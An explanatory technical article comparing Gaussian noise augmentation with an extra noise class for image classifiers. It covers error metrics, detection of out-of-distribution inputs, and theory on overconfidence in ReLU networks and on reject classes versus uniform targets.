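# Training image classifiers with Gaussian noise and a noise class to handle out-of-distribution inputs

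## Two ways of training on noise, and how errors are counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled example pictures. A digit classifier will return a digit for any picture, even a letter of the alphabet, a holiday photo or static. Classifiers also make more mistakes on pictures that do belong to a class on their list when fog, a cheap sensor or heavy compression has degraded them.

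Researchers have used random noise to train image classifiers in two ways. The noise is usually Gaussian, meaning that software draws an independent random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 typically changes a pixel by about a tenth of the full range. The first method, noise augmentation, adds noise to labelled photographs and keeps their labels, so a noisy photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat". It aims to help the classifier give correct answers on degraded pictures. The second method trains the classifier on noise images, which consist of random pixel values and show no object, and assigns them to a noise class, an extra output beside the K real classes. It aims to make the classifier refuse pictures that show nothing it knows.

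### From pixels to probabilities

For each picture the network computes one number per class, the logit, written $z_c$ for class $c$. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. With $C$ outputs,

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{C} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

If three classes have logits of 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 9.41. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 79%, 17.5% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

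Training also needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are, and the standard one is the cross-entropy loss. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, write it in a weighted form that covers both ways of training on noise. For a single image it is

$$\ell = -\left(w_1 t_1 \log y_1 + w_2 t_2 \log y_2 + \dots + w_C t_C \log y_C\right)$$

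Here $t_c$ is the target for class $c$, and $w_c$ is a weight for how much that class counts. Training lowers the average of $\ell$ over all the images. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and all weights are 1. The loss on one image is then minus the logarithm of the probability of its correct class. In the example it is 0.24 if the first class is correct and 3.24 if the third is. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is $y_c - t_c$, so a training step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, with the largest decreases for the wrong classes that have the highest probability.

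### High confidence on static

The largest softmax probability, which seems a natural measure of a network's confidence, can be high even on noise, where the probability would ideally be spread evenly across the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a plain three-layer network, 256 units wide, on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. On images of Gaussian noise, its predicted class had an average probability of 91%, higher than the 86% average on the digits it misclassified. Two larger networks, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each averaged 77% on Gaussian noise.

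*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports a figure much lower than 91% for Inception-v4, a network with 1,000 classes. Over 100 random noise images, the class with the highest average probability was "kite", at about 8%, which is still some eighty times an even share. If all the losing logits tie, the top class among ten needs a lead of about 4.5 to reach 91%, because $e^{4.5}$ is roughly 90 and each of the nine rivals adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The same lead over 999 rivals yields 8%. So the two networks may have reacted to noise about equally strongly, with the probability split among more classes in Inception-v4. This is a simplification, because real logits do not tie and both figures are averages. The number of classes also cannot be the whole explanation, since the CIFAR-100 network reached 77% with 100 classes.

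Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs to the exponential in the softmax, which magnifies a modest lead of one logit over the others. The logits also need not shrink as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier with K real classes must divide all its probability among them, even when the input belongs to none. Adding a noise class provides another output for that probability.

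### Corrupted pictures and unknown inputs

Static is one example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, an input unlike the training data. The term covers two situations that call for opposite responses, and much confusion in this literature comes from conflating them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Researchers generally test whether a classifier still labels inputs correctly under covariate shift (generalisation) and whether it flags inputs from new classes under semantic shift (detection).

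Noise augmentation addresses corrupted images of known classes, such as a grainy photo of a cat, which the classifier should still label "cat". A noise class is meant for unknown inputs. If a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a tractor, for example, it should refuse to label it as either.

Noise may be a poor substitute for real objects of unknown classes. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) divides unknown inputs further into novel ones, which show real objects of other classes, and unrecognisable ones, which contain nothing meaningful. Noise images are all unrecognisable. Bisgin and colleagues object to using random noise as test data for unknown classes because success on it does not show how a method handles real objects of classes it was not trained on. The same objection can be raised against training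 on noise, but an experiment can settle whether it holds there.

### The two training procedures

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, give a clear recipe for noise augmentation:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1.
2. Select half of them.
3. For every pixel value of each selected photograph, draw a fresh Gaussian number with standard deviation σ and add it. Set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.
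4. Keep every label as it was.
5. Compute the cross-entropy over the K real outputs, update the network, and go on to the next batch.

For the noisy half, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss over photographs $x$ with labels $y$ and over noise $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

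The other half of the batch stays clean to protect accuracy on unaltered pictures. Rusak and colleagues tune σ, either fixing it or picking it at random from a short list, and they start from a network that already classifies well. They report that earlier work by Ford and colleagues added noise to every image, varied σ at random between 0 and a maximum, and trained from scratch. Results described as "training with Gaussian noise" can therefore differ for reasons other than the noise itself.

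A noise class needs one more output and a supply of noise images. For the extra output one can follow Bisgin and colleagues, who call it a garbage class and train it on photographs of objects outside the known classes. For the images, Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, supply a recipe. Put together:

1. Build the network with K+1 outputs.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel over all training photographs.
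3. For each batch, make noise images by drawing every pixel value from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Label every noise image K+1. Leave the photographs and their labels alone.
5. Compute the weighted cross-entropy over all K+1 outputs and update the network.
6. Draw new noise images on each pass through the data, so that the network cannot memorise particular ones.

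Zada and colleagues gave their noise images the labels of real classes, to enlarge classes with too few photographs, so their gains in accuracy are not evidence that a noise class helps. Their finding about batch normalisation probably does apply to a noise class. Many networks use this step, which rescales internal signals by the mean and variance of the current batch. When photographs and noise images shared a batch, the common mean and variance fitted neither group, and accuracy fell below that of a network trained without noise images. Normalising the two groups separately fixed the problem. The statistics mix however the images are labelled, so if an experiment with a noise class fails, normalisation may be the cause.

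The weights in step 5 keep a large class from dominating. Bisgin and colleagues set $w_c = N/(C N_c)$, where $N$ is the number of training images, $C$ the number of classes, and $N_c$ the number of training images in class $c$. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes. If 50,000 noise images are added as an eleventh class, each photograph gets a weight of 1.82 and each noise image 0.18, so all eleven classes contribute equally.

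In the earlier example, the three classes had logits of 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0. Adding a noise class with a logit of 4.0, whose exponential is 54.6, raises the sum from 9.41 to 64.0. The first class drops from 79% to about 12%, and the noise class gets 85%. The real classes keep their relative proportions, so the first still has 79% of the probability they share. A noise class can take probability from the real classes, but it doesn't help choose among them at prediction time.

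A uniform target also trains a classifier to refuse, but without an extra output. For inputs that belong to none of the K real classes, the trainer sets the target for each class to 1/K. In the three-class example, this loss is 1.74, compared with a minimum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are equal, so training flattens the distribution. The user then has to infer refusal from low probabilities for every class, whereas a noise class makes it explicit.

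Any such method relies on its training examples resembling the unknown inputs it will receive in use. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) states this assumption formally for a background class, which is another name for an output trained on inputs outside the real classes. It assumes that if the network gives its background examples a probability near 1 of being unknown, then it will also give "unknown" a higher probability than any real class on the unknown inputs it receives in use. The training loss does not guarantee this. For a noise class, the assumption is that a network trained to put static in that class will also put an image of a tractor there, if tractors are not one of the real classes.

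### What counts as an error

The clean test error is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier gets wrong. The noisy test error is the percentage it gets wrong after noise of a stated type and strength is added to those images. Both are unambiguous for a classifier with K outputs, because it assigns every image a real class, which is either right or wrong.

This no longer holds when the classifier has a noise class. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 noisy photographs, labels 600 correctly and 150 incorrectly, and assigns the other 250 to the noise class.

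| Way of counting | Errors | Images counted | Noisy test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal is an error | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| A refusal is not an error | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Only accepted images count | 150 | 750 | 20% |

All of these are defensible, but if a paper reports only one of them as "noisy test error", readers can't compare it with other results. The 15% figure is especially easy to abuse, because a classifier that refused every image would score zero. For the same reason, a report of the error among accepted images should also give the share of images refused.

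A fairer comparison with an ordinary classifier ignores the noise output and takes the highest-scoring of the K real classes for every image, including those the classifier refused. The error is then between 15% (if all 250 refused photographs would have been labelled correctly) and 40% (if none would). This error measures only how training on noise images affected the classifier's ability to distinguish the real classes. It doesn't measure how useful the refusals are. Spratling's detection accuracy rate, which credits a refusal when the label would have been wrong, is one attempt to measure that.

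### Measuring detection

An unknown input has no correct class, so all that matters is whether the classifier rejects it. Researchers usually give each image a score and accept the image if its score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the largest probability among the real classes, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used in their experiments. Bisgin and colleagues keep this score even when the network has an extra output, because a high probability on that output already lowers the probabilities of the real classes.

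A false positive here is an unknown image that the classifier accepts. To measure the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, the tester picks the threshold that accepts 95% of known images and reports the percentage of unknown images it also accepts. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 known photographs and 300 of 1,000 noise images, the rate is 30%. Lower is better, and a score that could not distinguish known from unknown images would give 95%.

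AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random known image scores above a random unknown one, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. Some authors treat the unknown images, rather than the known ones, as the positives. This doesn't change the AUROC but does change the false positive rate, so the convention matters when comparing false positive rates between papers.

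AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be very confident on noise and still have a high AUROC. The MNIST network that gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence had an AUROC of 90% on that same noise, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. A high enough confidence threshold would therefore have caught much of the noise without special training. A noise class has to do better than this threshold, not just better than a classifier that answers every input.

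Neither metric measures whether the accepted images get the right labels. Spratling points out that a classifier could label every image it accepts at random and still have an excellent AUROC. Bisgin and colleagues discourage using AUROC at all, and their results support this. In one of their tests, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown images showed subjects such as vehicles and food. With the largest logit as the score, an ordinary network and one with a garbage class had almost the same AUROC, 96.9% and 96.8%. But when they set the threshold to accept only one unknown image in a thousand, the ordinary network accepted and correctly labelled 14.2% of the dogs, and the network with the garbage class 2.3%.

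According to Spratling, the rate at 95% acceptance also has a weakness, because testers set a separate threshold for each collection of unknown images, whereas a classifier in use must apply a single threshold to all of them.

### Where the two aims collide

A trainer could use noise augmentation and a noise class together, but their labels conflict when the noise is strong. At σ = 0.05 a photograph of a cat is plainly a cat. As σ grows, the picture eventually becomes indistinguishable from a noise image. Noise augmentation still labels it "cat", while the noise class procedure labels a practically identical picture K+1. If the network's outputs are those in the example above, with 12% for the first class and 85% for noise, the loss on a noisy photograph of the first class is 2.16, up from 0.24.

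Where that point lies is uncertain. Zada and colleagues tried photographs with heavy added noise in place of their noise images and found that the benefit levelled off at a standard deviation of about 75, where they judged the picture to be practically pure noise. They presumably used the usual 0 to 255 scale, which makes this a σ of about 0.29. The picture may still be recoverable at that level, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging over blocks of four by four pixels cuts the noise to about 0.07, while any shape larger than a block survives. A network can do this kind of averaging, and a large photograph gives it more pixels to average than a CIFAR thumbnail does. Whether an object can still be recognised therefore depends on the size of the image and of the object as well as on σ.

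The conflict also affects pictures that are not borderline. Spratling expects a classifier that tolerates changes in appearance to accept more unknown objects, and one that readily rejects unknown objects to also reject corrupted pictures of known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) provides some evidence for the second effect. It describes a network trained to be highly uncertain away from the training data, a method related to the uniform target. The network became better at detecting most kinds of unknown class but worse at classifying known classes under covariate shift. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not use a noise class.

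Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should classify corrupted images or refuse them. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with ensembles, counts every corrupted image of a known class as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees about severe cases, arguing that some artefacts make an image unusable for its task and that it is then safer to discard the prediction. It treats corruptions as a continuum from harmless to disabling, with no universally defined boundary between images a classifier should classify and those it should refuse. Whether the 250 refusals in the table are mistakes therefore depends on how noisy the photographs were and what the classifier was meant to do.

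## What theory predicts for noisy images and for a noise class

Some effects of training on noise follow from the loss alone. For noise augmentation, one can calculate how the added noise changes the loss that training minimises, and for a noise class, what an ideal classifier would output. These calculations depend on conditions that real networks only partly meet.

### Averaging the loss over noise

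Let $L(x)$ be the loss on a photograph $x$ with its label fixed, and let $\delta$ be the noise. If the loss is smooth and the noise weak, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \delta_i \delta_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Training draws fresh noise again and again, so the average over draws is what counts. Each $\delta_i$ has mean zero, which removes the middle term. The noise at different pixels is independent, so $\delta_i\delta_j$ averages to zero unless $i=j$, when it averages to $\sigma^2$. That leaves

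$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) write out this derivation in *Adding noise to the input of a model* and note that it holds for any loss.

A one-pixel image shows where the extra term comes from. Suppose the loss is 0.10 at the clean value, 0.05 if the pixel is 0.1 darker and 0.25 if it is 0.1 brighter. If noise makes either change with equal probability, the average loss is 0.15. This is 0.05 above the clean loss because the loss curves upwards, so brightening the pixel raises the loss by 0.15 while darkening it lowers the loss by only 0.05. If the loss were linear, the two changes would cancel and the average would stay at 0.10.

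For a linear classifier with two classes the trace has a simple form. If $w$ is the vector of pixel weights and $y$ the probability of one of the classes, the added term is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The term does not depend on the label. It is largest at $y=0.5$ and close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain, so to this order noise augmentation discourages large weights mainly because of photographs near the boundary between the classes.

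### Bishop's equivalence and its conditions

The classic result on training with noise connects it to regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to the loss to keep the learned function simple. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared derivatives of that function. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, started from the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ between an output $y$ and its target $t$. For this loss the expansion adds

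$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

The squared slope acts as a Tikhonov penalty on steep outputs. The other part is a problem because it has no lower bound, but Bishop argued that it can be dropped. At the minimum of the total loss, the output at each $x$ equals the average target there, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over targets, $y-t$ is therefore nearly zero, and the other part disappears to the order of the calculation. Minimising the error on noisy inputs then gives the same function as minimising the error on clean inputs with a slope penalty.

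Current image classifiers use cross-entropy, for which the equivalence in the title doesn't strictly hold. The same argument leaves a penalty of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{y(1-y)}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

This is positive, but Bishop notes that it is not of the standard Tikhonov form, because its strength depends on the output. For the linear classifier above, it reduces to the term already given. Bishop also treated each output as a separate yes-or-no decision, whereas in a softmax each output depends on the others.

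The argument that the second-derivative term vanishes assumes weak noise, plenty of data, and a network flexible enough to reach the global minimum. During training, the network is not at that minimum. Rifai and colleagues warn that if its outputs are too high or too low on average, the term may reward strong curvature and lead training to a poor solution. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) studies the corresponding term for noise added to a network's weights. Experiments that removed that term showed that it harmed training. The same may not hold for input noise, but the result is a reason not to treat the term as negligible just because it vanishes at the global minimum.

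Rifai and colleagues also compared training with noise to training with the slope penalty itself. If weak noise acts as a slope penalty, the two should work about equally well. On MNIST digits, their network had a clean test error of 1.82% with ordinary training, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty. On USPS, another collection of digits, noise and penalty both gave 4.85%, down from 5.74%. These similar error rates fit the theory, although two different functions can have the same error rate. Using both on MNIST gave 1.19%, but the gain over the penalty alone is only 12 of the 10,000 test images. The agreement was weaker for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. These networks seemed to benefit less from noise than from the penalty alone, and most image classifiers since then have used ReLU or similar units.

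Newer theory still assumes weak noise. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that adds noise to blends of two photographs, both at the input and in hidden layers, and penalises the network for giving different outputs on differently altered copies of the same photograph. The paper proves a lower bound on the method's loss. This bound includes the worst loss within a small distance of each training photograph, along with terms for stability and smoothness, so training that lowers the loss also limits that worst case. The proof assumes a two-class loss and a network that already classifies all its training photographs correctly. It also has an error term that vanishes only as the noise shrinks to zero, so it gives no guarantee at a fixed σ such as 0.1.

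### The distance to the boundary

The expansion can be badly wrong about a photograph that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. For example, suppose a two-class linear classifier has a weight vector of norm 100, and the correct logit for a photograph leads by 13.8, which gives the wrong class a probability of about one in a million. At σ = 0.1, the expansion predicts that noise will increase the loss by 0.00005. But the noise shifts the lead with a standard deviation of 10, so the lead becomes negative in about 8% of draws and the true average loss is about 0.4. The expansion uses only the curvature at the photograph itself, where the loss is almost flat, and doesn't account for the nearby decision boundary.

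A direct calculation avoids this problem. Let a photograph lie at distance $m$ from a flat boundary, on the correct side, and let $n$ be the vector of length 1 that points straight away from the boundary. After the noise, its distance is

$$m + \sum_i n_i\delta_i$$

The sum is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\sum_i n_i^2 = \sigma^2$, however many pixels the picture has. The classifier errs when the total falls below zero, which happens with probability

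$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. With $m = 0.2$, the noisy test error on this photograph is 2.3% at σ = 0.1 and 15.9% at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.4 it is 30.9%. To get the error at σ = 0.2 back down to 2.3%, training would have to double the distance to 0.4.

With a flat boundary, the error depends only on the ratio of $m$ to σ, so if training at σ = 0.1 moves the boundary away from a photograph, the error on that photograph falls at every other σ too. The only reason to expect a network with such a boundary to do well at one noise level and badly at another is that moving the boundary away from some photographs may bring it closer to others. Neural networks have curved boundaries, though, and in thousands of dimensions curvature can make performance differ much more sharply between noise levels.

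### Why one σ need not cover another

A CIFAR photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The squared length of a noise vector is the sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian numbers, each with mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^4$. With $d$ for the number of values, the sum has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. Taking the square root gives

$$\text{length} \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{spread of the length} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}$$

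At σ = 0.1 the length of the noise vector is about 5.54, with a spread of 0.07. At σ = 0.2 it is about 11.1, with a spread of 0.14. The noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and changing σ moves them to a different shell. The gap between the two shells is about 39 times the spread of the outer one. If a network is trained on clean photographs and noise at exactly σ = 0.1, its training data will in practice include no examples from the outer shell or from the space between the clean photograph and the inner shell.

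The loss therefore constrains the network's behaviour at σ = 0.2 only through whatever regularity the network has. The network could learn one way to classify clean pictures and another for pictures with noise of σ = 0.1, and have no suitable way to classify anything noisier. It could distinguish the two kinds of picture by their noise level. Pure noise with 3,072 values is enough to estimate σ to within about 1.3%. A photograph underneath makes this harder, but smooth areas such as sky still reveal the noise level.

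However, the shells are separate only in the total length of the noise vector. Along any single direction, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, and these two distributions overlap heavily. If a network's decision depends on a few broad features, each averaging over many pixels, much of what it learns at one σ will carry over to the other. The geometry shows that overfitting to one σ is possible, but only measurements on trained networks can show how much occurs.

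The expansion leads to a similar conclusion. Its next term is

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^4 L}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j^2}$$

(Rifai and colleagues keep only the part with $i=j$, but for Gaussian noise the mixed pairs also remain after averaging.) Doubling σ multiplies the curvature term by 4 and this term by 16. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore strengthens the effect of the noise and also changes which properties of the loss carry the most weight. Drawing σ at random between 0 and a maximum, as Ford and colleagues do, is the obvious way to fill the gaps between shells.

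With clipping, noise can only brighten a black pixel. At σ = 0.1, it brightens such a pixel by about 0.04 on average, so the slope term no longer drops out of the expansion. This has little effect on mid-grey photographs, but it matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black.

The same geometry also gives a reason to doubt that noise will help with other corruptions. Suppose haze brightens every value in a CIFAR photograph by 0.1. This change has length 5.54, the same as noise at σ = 0.1, but the noise's component in the direction of uniform brightening is typically only 0.1. It would have to be 55 standard deviations out to match the haze. Noise pushes the photograph at distance 0.2 from a flat boundary across it in 2.3% of draws, while the haze pushes it across every time if at least 3.7% of the haze's length points towards the boundary. A network can be reliable on the whole noise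 shell and still fail on a change of the same size, unless it happens to have learned features that withstand both.

### The ideal output of a noise class

Noise augmentation changes the loss around each photograph, whereas a noise class changes what the network should output for every possible image. Let $p(x)$ be the density of known images, $q(x)$ the density of noise images, and π the share of noise images in training. Among training images at or very near $x$, the fraction that are noise is

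$$r(x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ is noise. If the network gives the noise class probability $y$ at $x$, its average loss for telling noise from known images is $-r\log y - (1-r)\log(1-y)$. The derivative is zero at $y = r$, so $r(x)$ is the ideal output of the noise class. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also show that the real classes should ideally share the remaining $1-r(x)$ in proportion to how probable each class is for a known image at $x$.

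In one dimension, let known inputs and noise inputs both follow normal distributions with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for known inputs and 3 for noise, and set π to 0.5. At $x=0$ the density is 0.399 for known inputs and 0.133 for noise, so $r = 0.133/0.532 = 0.25$. At $x=3$ the densities are 0.0044 and 0.081, and $r$ is 0.95. $r$ exceeds one half at distances of more than 1.57 from the centre, where about 12% of known inputs lie. An ideal classifier would put those inputs in the noise class because noise is more common there.

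The loss weights affect this trade-off because they change the effective π. If every class counts equally, as in the work of Bisgin and colleagues, the noise class has an effective share of 1/11 when there are ten real classes. The output at $x=3$ drops to 0.65, the crossing point moves out to 2.77, and the share of known inputs beyond it falls to 0.6%.

In this example the noise surrounds the known inputs on both sides. If the noise instead has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, $r$ is practically 1 at $x=5$. At $x=-5$, which is just as far from the known data, $r$ is below $10^{-80}$, and the ideal classifier accepts the input as known with near certainty. Known inputs are extremely rare at $-5$, but noise inputs are rarer still, and the classifier's output depends only on the ratio between them. A noise class therefore measures whether an input looks more like the training noise than like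 the known data, not whether the input is unusual.

Zada and colleagues generate noise images with the mean and standard deviation of the training photographs. Ignoring clipping, the density of this noise at an image depends only on the image's distance from the mean colours, measured in those standard deviations. An average photograph is about as far from the mean colours as an average noise image, so a photograph of a tractor has roughly the same noise density $q$ as static. If the real classes are cats and dogs and their density $p$ is low enough at the tractor, the formula gives an $r$ near 1, and the ideal classifier rejects the tractor.

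Training gives a real network no comparable basis for rejecting a photograph of a tractor, because no realistic number of noise images will include anything like one. The network only has to separate static from photographs, and it can do that with a crude test of how strongly neighbouring pixels agree. That test would group the tractor with the cats. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal discriminator between known images and uniform noise ranks images in the same order as the density $p$. They consider it unreasonable to expect such a discriminator to be informative about photographs of other classes, and in their tests both it and direct estimates of the density did poorly. They also stress that their results describe the limit of ideal training, which real training may approach arbitrarily slowly. With a noise class, the ideal classifier can therefore reject a photograph of an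 unfamiliar object that a practical network accepts.

### ReLU networks far from the data

Where training provides no examples, the architecture decides the output. For ReLU networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens at great distances. Since each unit either passes its signal on or outputs zero, the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Let $v_k$ be the vector of slopes for class $k$ in a region, and $a_k$ the constant. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$:

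1. The scaled input $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and enter it again, and since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one for good.
2. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$, a straight line in $\alpha$.
3. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ gains on all the others at a constant rate. Its softmax probability tends to 1.

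With slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 for two classes and equal constants, the leading class has a probability of 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. It holds for almost every $x$, and the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the assumption. They also show that the problem is specific to the architecture, since radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

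But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image can't move outwards indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how far the effect reaches, Hein and colleagues multiplied each uniform noise image by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the results back to valid pixel values, and the networks still had over 95% confidence on more than 98% of them. The clipped images are unusual, since a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the values at the maximum. The test shows that valid images with very high confidence are easy to construct, but the theorem does not explain high confidence on ordinary noise images.

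The theorem also applies to a network with a noise class, since the extra logit is one more linear function. Certainty far from the data is then harmless if the noise class wins, but the theorem does not determine which class wins. The theorem is less favourable to training towards a uniform target. Even after Hein and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 network this way on worst-case noise, scaling inputs by a median factor of 45.3 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence.

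The theorem doesn't apply to some newer architectures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the internal signals of each image separately, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't, because it uses the statistics of the training images, so an unusual input can still produce signals of any size. Bounded logits stop confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%, but a bound of 99.9%, for example, would still allow overconfident predictions.

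### Reject class or uniform target

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the theorem to argue for a reject class over a uniform target. They consider training on unknown inputs near the edge of the known data, hoping that the network will also respond correctly to inputs farther out. A uniform target trains the network to have low confidence near the edge. For confidence to stay low at great distances, at least two classes would have to tie for the steepest slope in every outermost region, and nothing in training enforces such ties. With a reject class, the reject logit only has to have the steepest slope in each outermost region. This is much easier to achieve, because a lead in slope survives small changes in the weights that would break an exact tie.

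Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that training will find this solution, and they support it with experiments in two dimensions. The training inputs also have to follow the whole edge of the known data. If they leave a gap, the outermost region beyond it may belong to a real class, as −5 did in the example above. When the training inputs cover the whole space of unknown inputs, Vernekar and colleagues regard the choice between the two methods as arbitrary, and they count random noise among such cases. But for photographs, noise images in 3,072 dimensions neither follow the edge of the known data nor cover the space, so neither half of the analysis fits a noise class well.

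Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two objectives by a different route, through their ideal outputs. With a uniform target, the training images near $x$ call for the real class probabilities in a fraction $1-r$ of cases and for $1/K$ in the rest. If known and unknown images have the same relative weight in both methods, the ideal output for class $k$ is the average,

$$(1-r(x))\,P(k\mid x,\text{known}) + \frac{r(x)}{K}$$

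Both methods estimate the probability $r$ that an image is unknown and the probabilities of the classes if it is known, but they combine these estimates differently. With a reject class, a user can score an image $x$ by $1-r$ or by the highest output among the real classes, which is $(1-r)M$, where $M$ is the highest class probability if $x$ is known. With a uniform target, the highest output is $(1-r)(M-1/K)+1/K$.

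Two example images show the difference for ten classes. Image A is almost certainly known ($1-r = 0.98$) but is equally likely to belong to either of two classes ($M = 0.5$). Image B is equally likely to be known or unknown ($1-r = 0.5$), but its class is clear if it is known ($M = 0.96$).

| Score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject class: 1 minus its output | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Reject class: highest real-class output | 0.49 | 0.48 |
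| Uniform target: highest output | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The uniform target ranks B as more likely to be known, while the reject class ranks A higher with either score. If every known image has an unmistakable class, $M$ is always 1 and all three scores rank images in the same order. In the ideal limit, the choice of objective therefore matters only when known images can be ambiguous.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with one-euro coins. The classes are the issuing countries, half the photographs show the side that is the same everywhere, and the unknown training images show poker chips. For the common side, a classifier's best prediction is a probability of $1/K$ for every country. Training with a uniform target teaches it to give the same output for poker chips, so no score based on the outputs can distinguish the common side of a coin from a chip. A classifier with a reject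 class can separate them easily. The same can happen with noisy photographs. If noise removes all evidence of which class a photograph shows, but not the evidence that it shows a known class, a reject class can still separate it from unknown inputs, whereas a uniform target removes that distinction.

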